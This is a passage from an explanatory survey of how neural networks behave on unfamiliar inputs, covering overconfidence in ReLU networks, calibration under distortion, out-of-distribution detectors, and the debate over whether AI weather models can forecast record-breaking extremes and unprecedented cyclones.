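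exp(2x) / (exp(2x) + exp(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The classifier's confidence is 73% at x = 1, the edge of the training data. It rises to 99.3% at x = 5 and above 99.99% at x = 10, although there are no training examples near either point.

### The theorem on ReLU networks

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that a large family of networks behaves like this. A ReLU is an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Networks that combine ReLUs with linear steps, including many convolutional networks, divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, every score follows a linear formula:

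f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

The slopes v_k and the constant a_k differ between classes and between regions. By the theorem, if we multiply almost any input x by a growing factor α, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the same region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

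In the proof, the input αx moves outwards in a straight line as α grows. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter a region it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one. From then on, the scores are α(v_k · x) + a_k, and the gap between the leading class and each of the others grows linearly with α. The example with scores 2x and x is the simplest case.

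Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, does not prevent this, because a larger α cancels out the division. Radial basis function networks can prevent it, because they calculate their scores from the distances between the input and the training examples. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K.

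The theorem does not apply directly to pictures, because pixel values have a fixed range and cannot be multiplied without limit. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to multiply the pixel values of random noise images before a network became 99.9% confident. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the median factor was 8.1. When they moved the values back into the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images. So a network can be highly confident about meaningless images even within the permitted range, where the theorem does not guarantee it.

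### Calibration on corrupted pictures

Random noise is an extreme case. A camera is more likely to produce a blurred or badly lit picture of a familiar object, which still has a correct label. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested whether a network's confidence stays calibrated on such pictures in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities each, to CIFAR-10 and to ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

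They measured the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into groups B_s of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ_s (|B_s| / N) × |accuracy(B_s) − confidence(B_s)|

If a network is 90% confident about every picture and right about 70% of them, its ECE is 0.20.

The researchers compared several ways to improve confidence estimates. For temperature scaling, they chose the constant that gave the best probabilities on undistorted pictures held back from training. Dropout runs one network many times, switching off random parts each time, and averages the results. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks.

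| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

The figures cover all 80 combinations of distortion type and intensity. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted and slightly distorted pictures, but its error rose steeply as the distortion grew. The ensemble's error rose least, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong distortion, so the ensemble's advantage is not due only to its size.

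Ensembles were not the best method on every task. In one test, the researchers replaced some of the data used to predict clicks on advertisements with random values. The ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, about the same as the 0.097 of an unadjusted network, and temperature scaling raised it to 0.113. In a test on bacterial DNA that mixed known and unknown groups of bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences it was at least 90% confident about.

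*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current image models, unlike older ones, are often underconfident on familiar pictures. A shift pushes them towards overconfidence, as it did the older models, but because they start out underconfident, they can end up better calibrated than before the shift. Temperature scaling remains weak under a shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that under heavy cloud, temperature scaling left one model's ECE essentially unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 without it. The method uses a constant chosen on clear images, which doesn't account for how clouds affect the model's accuracy. Ensembles removed only part of the error.

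### Drift towards a cautious answer

The theorem might suggest that a network becomes more confident as its inputs become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the opposite is common. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, they report that outputs often approach a constant as inputs become less familiar. The constant is usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average loss if the network had to ignore its input:

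f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this output is 10% for each class. For a network that predicts a number with a margin of error, it is the average of the training labels with a wide margin.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets, with shifts such as corrupted photographs, sketches of familiar objects and product reviews by new users. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier did this, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant.

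Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training fits the weights to patterns in the training pictures. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that an unfamiliar picture matches these patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases determine most of the output. When they calculated what two small networks would output if the signal in a late layer were zero, the result was close to the optimal constant solution.

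The formula f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k roughly shows how this fits with the theorem. Scaling up the input makes the first term large, so the scores move apart and confidence rises. An input that matches the weights poorly makes the first term small, so the scores stay near the constants a_k. In the example with scores 2x and x, confidence approaches 100% as x grows and 50% as x approaches zero.

A network is therefore likely to be confident about an unfamiliar input that strongly triggers the features it uses, and cautious about one that triggers them weakly. The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report fit this description. Pictures of digits that they had altered to cause errors produced stronger signals than ordinary digits, and the outputs moved away from the constant. When they blurred photographs of faces, the outputs of a network that estimates age drifted towards its constant, but when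 they added impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels sharply, the network predicted higher ages. They suggest that it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

The drift towards caution is also often incomplete. Hein and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test pictures and 80% on photographs of house numbers, still far above the 10% of an even guess among its ten classes. A more cautious network can also be poorly calibrated. If blur lowers a network's confidence from 95% to 80% and its accuracy from 95% to 60%, the network has become more overconfident even though its confidence has fallen.

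Kang and colleagues showed how to use the drift. They set up a task in which a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining to answer earns 0. They trained a network to predict the points for each option instead of naming the class. With ten classes, naming any given class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, so a network that drifts towards its constant prediction will decline to answer. The network declined more often as they added more noise. An ordinary classifier on the same task almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

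### What detectors measure

Engineers also build separate detectors that score how unfamiliar each picture is and flag those scoring above a threshold. Researchers usually report a detector's AUC, the probability that it scores a random unfamiliar picture higher than a random familiar one. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, distinguishes near test sets, which resemble the training data, from far ones, such as handwritten digits for a classifier of photographs. Sources draw this boundary differently; for example, that text lists iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as near to ImageNet, while the widely used OpenOOD benchmark lists it as far.

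Many detectors use the classifier's uncertainty, and the simplest flags pictures on which softmax confidence is low. Others use its features, the list of numbers e(x) that the network computes just before the scores. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ describes how features vary within classes.

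Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither uncertainty nor distance is the right measure of whether a picture comes from a different distribution. Uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels, and distance measures how unusual the picture's features are. A classifier that has learned only to separate its own classes may lack the information needed to detect a picture from a different distribution. For example, a network that distinguishes cars from trucks may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence if the dog shares the features that set trucks apart.

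In their experiments, networks were uncertain about some familiar pictures and confident about some unfamiliar ones. Networks are uncertain about ImageNet photographs that contain several objects and could correctly have several labels, although these photographs come from the training distribution. Uncertainty separated them from truly unfamiliar pictures with an AUC of only about 0.6. The networks were as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, as on familiar pictures, and the detectors did no better than guessing on these textures. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

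Methods that detect unfamiliar pictures by their distance from the training data can fail just as badly. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in training had required it to tell the two apart. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

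The researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to see how much better a feature-based detector could be. A real detector can't be trained this way, because its makers do not know which unfamiliar pictures it will be given. Even with features from a very large network trained on internet pictures, the classifier's AUC on a difficult test set stayed more than five percentage points below perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the pictures.

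Real detectors did worse still, and much of the difference came from features that were irrelevant to telling familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. When the researchers kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

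### Proposed remedies and their limits

Ensembles are a popular remedy because they estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues object that this is uncertainty about which label is correct, not about whether a picture is unfamiliar. As familiar data accumulate, the candidate models increasingly agree, and with unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar pictures would still exist. They ran an experiment with three classes, representing uncertainty about a network's last layer, and found that detection of unfamiliar pictures got worse as the training set grew.

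The argument holds for a model whose parameters are fully determined by enough familiar data, but it may not hold for other models. In Young's puzzle about the two places, no amount of data from the first place settled the label at the second, so the candidates could keep disagreeing there. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles of image classifiers gave widely spread probabilities on pictures from an unrelated dataset. An ensemble can therefore help detect unfamiliar pictures in practice without measuring unfamiliarity itself.

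Adding a class for "none of these" requires examples of what belongs in it, though the approach seems more direct. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes when it receives an unfamiliar picture. It improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' test sets, but it cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures, which the classifier should still label correctly. Hein and colleagues used artificial noise for the same purpose, including noise optimised to make the network confident. This lowered their CIFAR-10 network's average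 confidence on pictures of house numbers from 80% to 26% without reducing its accuracy on familiar pictures. The network's average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs with different classes.

One could also model p(x), how common each input is, as Aldomà and colleagues recommend. Li and colleagues object that detection depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In their example, each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve around 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve of the same width around 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally common, though 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Its AUC is 0.86. Flagging the largest numbers gives 0.92 without any model of the familiar inputs, but this only works if one already knows on which side the unfamiliar inputs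 lie.

### Confusion without novelty

The difference between being uncertain and meeting something new also appears outside image classification. In *Reading the Room*, Aadithiyan (2026) studied a small world model, a network that learns to predict what happens next in a simulated environment. The main task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart. Aadithiyan calls the model confused when its predictions have been poor for several steps in a row. Confusion and novelty don't have to occur together, just as a driver can be lost for ten minutes on ordinary streets or easily find the way in a new town with good signs.

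The study used a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal state as its input. The probe's output closely followed a count of recent surprises in which older ones have less weight:

C_t = Σ_i γ^i × [1 if surprise at step t − i was above the median, otherwise 0]

With γ = 0.95, a surprise 13 steps ago has about half the weight of a current one. This weighted count explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, while the current surprise alone explained 52%.

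| Method | AUC on the confusion test | AUC on the novelty test |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the internal state | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble of five | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The confusion test compared states with the same current surprise but very different errors in reconstructing the observation. The probe separated them fairly well, while the ensemble did little better than guessing. On the novelty test, the ensemble did better than the probe. A monitor designed to detect either new inputs or a model's failures on familiar ones may therefore miss the other.

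This clear result holds for only one of three tasks. The probe's AUC on the confusion test was 0.62 to 0.67 on a reaching task and 0.32 to 0.40, worse than guessing, on a pendulum task. Aadithiyan attributes this to the test, which did not pick out confused states on those two tasks. Larger reconstruction errors went with a greater number of recent surprises on the cart task, but with slightly fewer on the other two. The probe was still somewhat useful for deciding when the model should check a real observation instead of relying on its own predictions. It beat a threshold on reconstruction error on two tasks, but a threshold on current surprise only on the reaching task.

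### Replies and current results

Some detectors appear to fail because of mistakes in the tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for unfamiliar documents that had an AUC of 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing. The classifier had been trained on memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran retrained the classifier without memos, the AUC rose to 0.911. But a check of 24 standard pairs of datasets found the warning sign of this mistake in only one, a pair known to be hard, so the mistake can't explain most weak results. Balachandran's corrected tests also support part of the critique. A classifier given examples of the unfamiliar documents or pictures could use the network's responses to separate them almost perfectly from familiar ones, and no detector without such examples could match it.

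The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) changes the form of a classifier's output so that the network can assign belief to a set of classes, such as "cat or dog", without dividing it between them. The output can then represent ignorance instead of a guess, and the thesis reports that these networks detect unfamiliar inputs better than traditional ones. However, the sets still contain only known classes, so belief in the set of all classes means that the network cannot choose among them, which is not quite the same as "none of these".

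Detectors that use no unfamiliar pictures have improved. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) introduces VarRatio, which compares a picture's distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all classes. A familiar picture tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, while an unfamiliar picture's distances tend to be more similar. The table gives averages over 11 ImageNet networks. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

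| Detector | Near, AUC | Near, missed | Far, AUC | Far, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.772 | 73% | 0.852 | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance, improved version | 0.799 | 64% | 0.923 | 34% |
| VarRatio | 0.820 | 60% | 0.938 | 29% |

The ranking differs on near test sets for CIFAR-100, where softmax confidence did slightly better than VarRatio. Results also depend heavily on the classifier. The AUC of one common detector, which combines the raw scores without a softmax, ranged from 0.525 to 0.904 across the ImageNet networks.

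Higher published figures may come from detectors tuned on the same kind of unfamiliar picture used to test them. Lee and Kang trained a linear detector on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half, and its average AUC on ImageNet was 0.989. When they trained it only on other unfamiliar datasets, the AUC fell to 0.917 and the share of missed pictures rose from 5% to 35%. The detector had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' argument. It still beat the untuned VarRatio, which had an AUC of 0.891, so some of what it learned did apply to new kinds of picture. On CIFAR-100, however, it did worse than VarRatio, with an AUC of 0.747 against 0.808.

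A more promising way around the critique is to use a model trained on much more than the known classes. Vision-language models are trained on captioned pictures, and a detector can compare a picture with the names of the known classes and with "negative" texts that describe other things. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.967 on textures, with 18% missed, and 0.842 on one of the near test sets for ImageNet, with 61% missed. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUC on handwritten digits was 1.000.

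Far pictures are thus becoming easy to detect, but most near ones are still missed. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 pictures, 100 of them unfamiliar, and VarRatio performs as it did on ImageNet. VarRatio mistakenly flags 495 familiar pictures. It also flags about 71 of the unfamiliar ones if they are far, or about 40 if they are near. In the near case, the classifier labels the other 60 or so as known classes without any warning.

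## AI weather models and record-breaking weather

An AI weather model outputs numbers, such as tomorrow's temperature in London, so in principle it could forecast a value higher than any in its training data. Researchers disagree about whether current models do this when such extremes are coming. This matters for public warnings because people are least prepared for weather far beyond past records.

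### How AI models forecast the weather

Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. AI weather models learn from past weather instead. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. FourCastNet, from the chip company Nvidia, uses 20 variables, such as pressure and wind, on a global grid. From their values x(t) at one time, it predicts their values six hours later:

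x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here M is the network and θ its parameters. The network then takes its own output as the next input, so a five-day forecast needs 20 six-hour steps. Models of this kind run thousands of times faster than physics-based ones and now often beat them on average accuracy.

### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, are rated from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, and the strongest have the lowest pressure at their centre. The researchers deleted every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed a quarter of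 the training data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. They also made four other training sets for comparison.

| Training set | Samples left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random quarter, none of them with strong cyclones | About as good as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa | Much too weak |
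| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Those with such pressure in that region | In that region, between the two results above |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Those with such pressure in that region | In that region, between the two results above |

The researchers trained five networks on each set, from different random starting values, and tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. They ran each network from 51 slightly different starting states per storm, because nobody knows the exact state of the atmosphere.

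One of the storms was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. Networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and their forecast pressures stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. Across the 20 storms, when a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken towards the range in that data. Nothing in their output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

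The smaller amount of data can't explain this, because the random set was just as small. Nor can a general tendency of AI models to smooth out peaks, because all 25 networks had the same design and training procedure. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts kept the balance between wind and pressure that physics requires in a cyclone. Near the storm's centre, forecasts from the networks trained on the full set and from those trained without strong cyclones both lacked this balance. The researchers conclude that the main cause of the failure was the lack of strong cyclones in the training data rather than the missing balance.

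Training on storms outside the tropics didn't help the networks forecast tropical cyclones. Those storms often have pressures below 988 hPa and remained in every training set, so the training data always included pressures that low. But they get their energy from a different process than tropical cyclones do, and their winds depend less closely on their pressure.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that such storms would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, and for three of 13 storms they did about as well as the network trained on the full data. This surprised the researchers, because the data implicitly include location, so a network could have learned a separate rule for each ocean. A storm that is unprecedented in one region can therefore resemble storms from another region in the model's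 training data.

Standard tests revealed none of this. All versions had similar accuracy for global and tropical weather, and the version trained without strong cyclones predicted cyclone paths and the strength of weak cyclones about as well as the full version. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations. If a model's squared error at those points was typical to begin with and then doubled, with no change elsewhere, its global average would rise by only about 0.5%. Category 5 storms occupy an even smaller area.

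The experiment covers one model and one kind of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet partly because it needs relatively little computing power to train, although each network still took about a week on four powerful chips. They expect other models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they have not shown this.

### Heat, cold and wind records

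In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for real weather that went beyond the training data, rather than retraining models. They defined a record separately for each grid cell and calendar month, such as the highest August temperature in one cell between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, ERA5 contained 162,751 new heat records over land in 2020, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many of these, because each cell and time counts separately.

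Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Over all days, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES, and GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors. On days with records, HRES was better at nearly every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it describes). The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how far the weather would exceed the old ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to that margin, as if the forecasts had what the researchers call an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme values in the training data. HRES also underestimated heat and wind records, but by much less.

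Zhang and colleagues attribute this to extrapolation. A network trained only on past weather has no examples of record-breaking conditions, whereas physical equations still apply to them. They recommend that weather services keep running physics-based models alongside AI models.

### Why an average forecast rarely shows a record

Two papers from October 2026 dispute this explanation: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues). Both point out that the AI models in the comparison are trained to predict a single number with a low squared error. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, even if that average is unlikely to occur.

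Suppose that, given everything known today, the temperature in four days has a 10% chance of being 43°C and a 90% chance of being 38°C. The average is

0.1 × 43 + 0.9 × 38 = 38.5°C

A forecast f has an expected squared error of 2.25 + (f − 38.5)², where 2.25 is the variance of the outcome. The expected error is 2.25 for a forecast of 38.5°C, 2.5 for 38°C, and 22.5 for 43°C. If the local record is 40°C, a model that has learned the probabilities perfectly and minimizes this error will never forecast a record here. It would do so only if the chance of 43°C were above 40%, because 0.4 × 43 + 0.6 × 38 = 40.

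A good forecast of the average should therefore predict too few records, and doing so doesn't show that the model has a ceiling. The forecast can still contain useful information. If a record follows one in ten forecasts of 38.5°C, a weather service can learn to read a 38.5°C forecast as a 10% chance of a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite Biegert and others (2026), who converted single-number forecasts into probabilities in this way. After this conversion, AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES forecasts did.

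HRES follows one possible course of the weather from one starting state, so it can show a sharp peak that an averaged forecast would smooth away. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two types confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

### Scoring only the days that broke records

Another problem with Zhang and colleagues' measure of intensity is that it counts only days on which a record fell. Over 100 days like the one in the example, the average forecast is 4.5 degrees too low on ten days and 0.5 degrees too high on the other 90, so its errors cancel out. Scored on only the ten hot days, the same forecast appears to be consistently 4.5 degrees too low.

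Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this for any ideal forecast of the average. If Z is the outcome, μ is its average given what the forecaster knows, and u is the threshold, then

μ − 𝔼[ Z | Z > u ] < 0

whenever outcomes above and below the threshold are both possible. Raising u can only make the gap larger or leave it unchanged. For example, suppose possible temperatures follow a bell curve around 38°C with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. On days above 40°C, the ideal forecast of 38°C is too low by 3.1 degrees on average. On days above 42°C it is too low by 4.7 degrees, and on days above 44°C by 6.6 degrees. The error grows almost in a straight line, as it did for the AI models, although this forecast has no ceiling.

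Choosing cases by their outcome also rewards exaggerated forecasts. Someone who forecast 43°C every day would have no error on the record days and a very large one on the rest. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To account for it, Zhang and colleagues also counted false alarms and missed records, and compared GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES did better in these tests too.

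The selection effect does not explain why HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on record days, because it also affects a single simulation. Suppose a physics-based model with the same information as the AI model gives 43°C on a random tenth of such days and 38°C on the others. On days that reach 43°C, its forecasts still average 38.5°C. Its typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is 4.7 degrees, slightly worse than the 4.5 degrees from forecasting 38.5°C every time. HRES must have had another advantage, perhaps more information about peaks or a tendency towards extreme values. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for more than 80% of heat records. If it had differed from the ensemble only by chance, it would have been above the average for roughly half of them.

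### Two versions of the truth

Part of HRES's advantage in forecasting temperature came from the data used to check the forecasts. Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the main AI models against ERA5 but HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of the current atmosphere that HRES starts from. They also scored versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the operational analysis, and HRES still did better.

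Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid and scored all four models against each dataset. The table gives the typical errors of two-day-ahead forecasts for the same set of ERA5 records.

| Model | Heat error, against ERA5 | Heat error, against the operational analysis | Wind error, against ERA5 | Wind error, against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
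| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48°C | 1.42°C | 1.60 m/s | 1.53 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For record heat, HRES is the worst model when forecasts are compared with one dataset and the best when the same forecasts for the same days are compared with the other. Cold records show the same reversal. The heat ranking also reverses on days when both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, so the choice of record days does not explain the reversal. Each model tends to do well against the kind of data its forecasts started from.

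ERA5 and the operational analysis often disagree about whether a record was broken. In 2020, ERA5 had 7,754 heat records on the coarser grid and the operational analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 appeared in both. The operational analysis has finer detail, which matters in mountains, but neither dataset is a direct measurement.

HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever dataset the researchers used to select the records and measure the errors. The criticism of Zhang and colleagues is therefore much weaker for wind than for temperature.

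### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Both October papers argue that a fair test should measure the chance a model gave a record before it happened. Weather services already estimate such chances by running a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting states. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 of these runs, called members. If five members reach 43°C, the forecast chance of reaching that temperature is 10%. Newer AI models also produce many possible outcomes. Google trained one of them, WeatherNext 2, with a proper scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score summed over every possible threshold, so training does not reward it for giving only the average.

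Wessel and colleagues compared heat forecasts for 2022 from the physics ensemble, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an earlier Google model. Using the operational analysis as the truth, they found that 39–45% of heat records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble. The figure was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for whether a record would be broken was 24% better than the physics ensemble's.

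In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in any member of the physics-based ensemble forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. For Brussels, however, the AI models at first forecast too high a temperature.

The raw physics ensemble missed many more records largely because its members were too similar and often too cool, not mainly because the AI models extrapolate better. Wessel and colleagues applied a simple statistical correction to the ensemble, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. This reduced its share of missed records to 9–16%, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. However, the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and the AI models still had better Brier scores.

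Weather stations provide a more independent check, since the AI models did not train on station data directly. The two AI ensembles still did better at 5,778 stations, where 50–52% of heat records were hotter than every member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the truth, the results were mixed, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at some lead times.

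They also count any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the version of WeatherNext 2 used for 2022 had been trained on data up to 2021. Its training data could therefore include temperatures as high as some of these records.

Van Velthoven and colleagues used a stricter threshold, based on records from 1979 to 2021. They compared four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of Google's GenCast, with the physics ensemble for 2022 weather. Their score covers all days but counts errors only beyond the record threshold, so it penalises both missed records and false alarms. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble for heat two days ahead and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the gains were 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold.

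The researchers then moved the threshold further beyond the old record, in units of how much each place's monthly extremes usually vary from year to year. At two units, the AI models' advantage for heat two days ahead rose to 55–62%. This is weak evidence that the models extrapolate well, because only 28 heat cases were that extreme and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, so AI models could gain a large advantage just by raising fewer false alarms. Even at the original threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days without a record, rather than from better forecasts of records that did occur. For the most extreme cold, however, WeatherNext 2 halved the error on the events themselves.

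The gains were weaker for wind. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble at the record threshold, but only one did so at every threshold and lead time. The other two, including WeatherNext 2, were about 5% worse than the physics ensemble ten days ahead at two units beyond the record. The fourth, the small version of GenCast, was worse for wind records throughout, although its results don't necessarily apply to the full model.

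These findings undermine the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records, but they do not contradict the cyclone experiment. When Britain first reached 40°C in July 2022, hotter countries had already recorded such temperatures. A model trained on the whole world could transfer what it had learned elsewhere, as FourCastNet did between oceans. Van Velthoven and colleagues make the same point about local records in general, and Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

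### Cyclones and other open questions

Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented tropical cyclones or extreme rainfall, which are too rare for the kind of statistics they used for heat. Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's true position a higher probability than the physics ensemble did. But the strongest winds FGN forecast were too weak, and the spread of its forecasts did not match its errors.

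The researchers selected storms that reached hurricane strength, so even an ideal forecast should be too weak on average. But the physics ensemble's average wind error for the same storms stayed below 10%. The training data may also be a cause. ERA5 itself underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, and FGN's storms were similar in strength to ERA5's even after the model was trained further on the operational analysis. If so, FGN may be accurately reproducing weak examples rather than failing to extrapolate beyond strong ones.

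*Forecast Verification Report*, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) at the US National Hurricane Center, shows that Google DeepMind's model was the best individual model for the strength of Atlantic storms that year and roughly matched the official forecasts at most lead times. The season included three Category 5 hurricanes. WUSF (2025), a Florida broadcaster, reports that Google's model correctly predicted Hurricane Melissa's path and Category 5 strength a week before it struck Jamaica, when other models disagreed about its path. The National Weather Service cautions against judging a new tool by one storm. These successes also don't answer Sun and colleagues' question, because earlier Category 5 storms were available for training.

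Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar difficulty with records, because these models learn from the same historical data. In slides from May 2026, the group said they were still evaluating such models. They do not appear to have published a reply to the October papers.

A more direct test would repeat the cyclone experiment with a probabilistic model, removing all strong storms from its training data and checking whether it assigns any realistic probability to a Category 5 storm. Wessel and colleagues recommend experiments of this kind, but they require retraining large models from scratch.

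Sun and colleagues want to fill the gap in the data with storms from physics-based simulations. Smart Cities Dive reports that they found as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI model's forecasts of events it would otherwise miss. According to the 2025 study, it is difficult in practice to place an artificial storm in a realistic global atmosphere without causing the model to make physically impossible forecasts.

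## Small changes in training that altered behaviour widely

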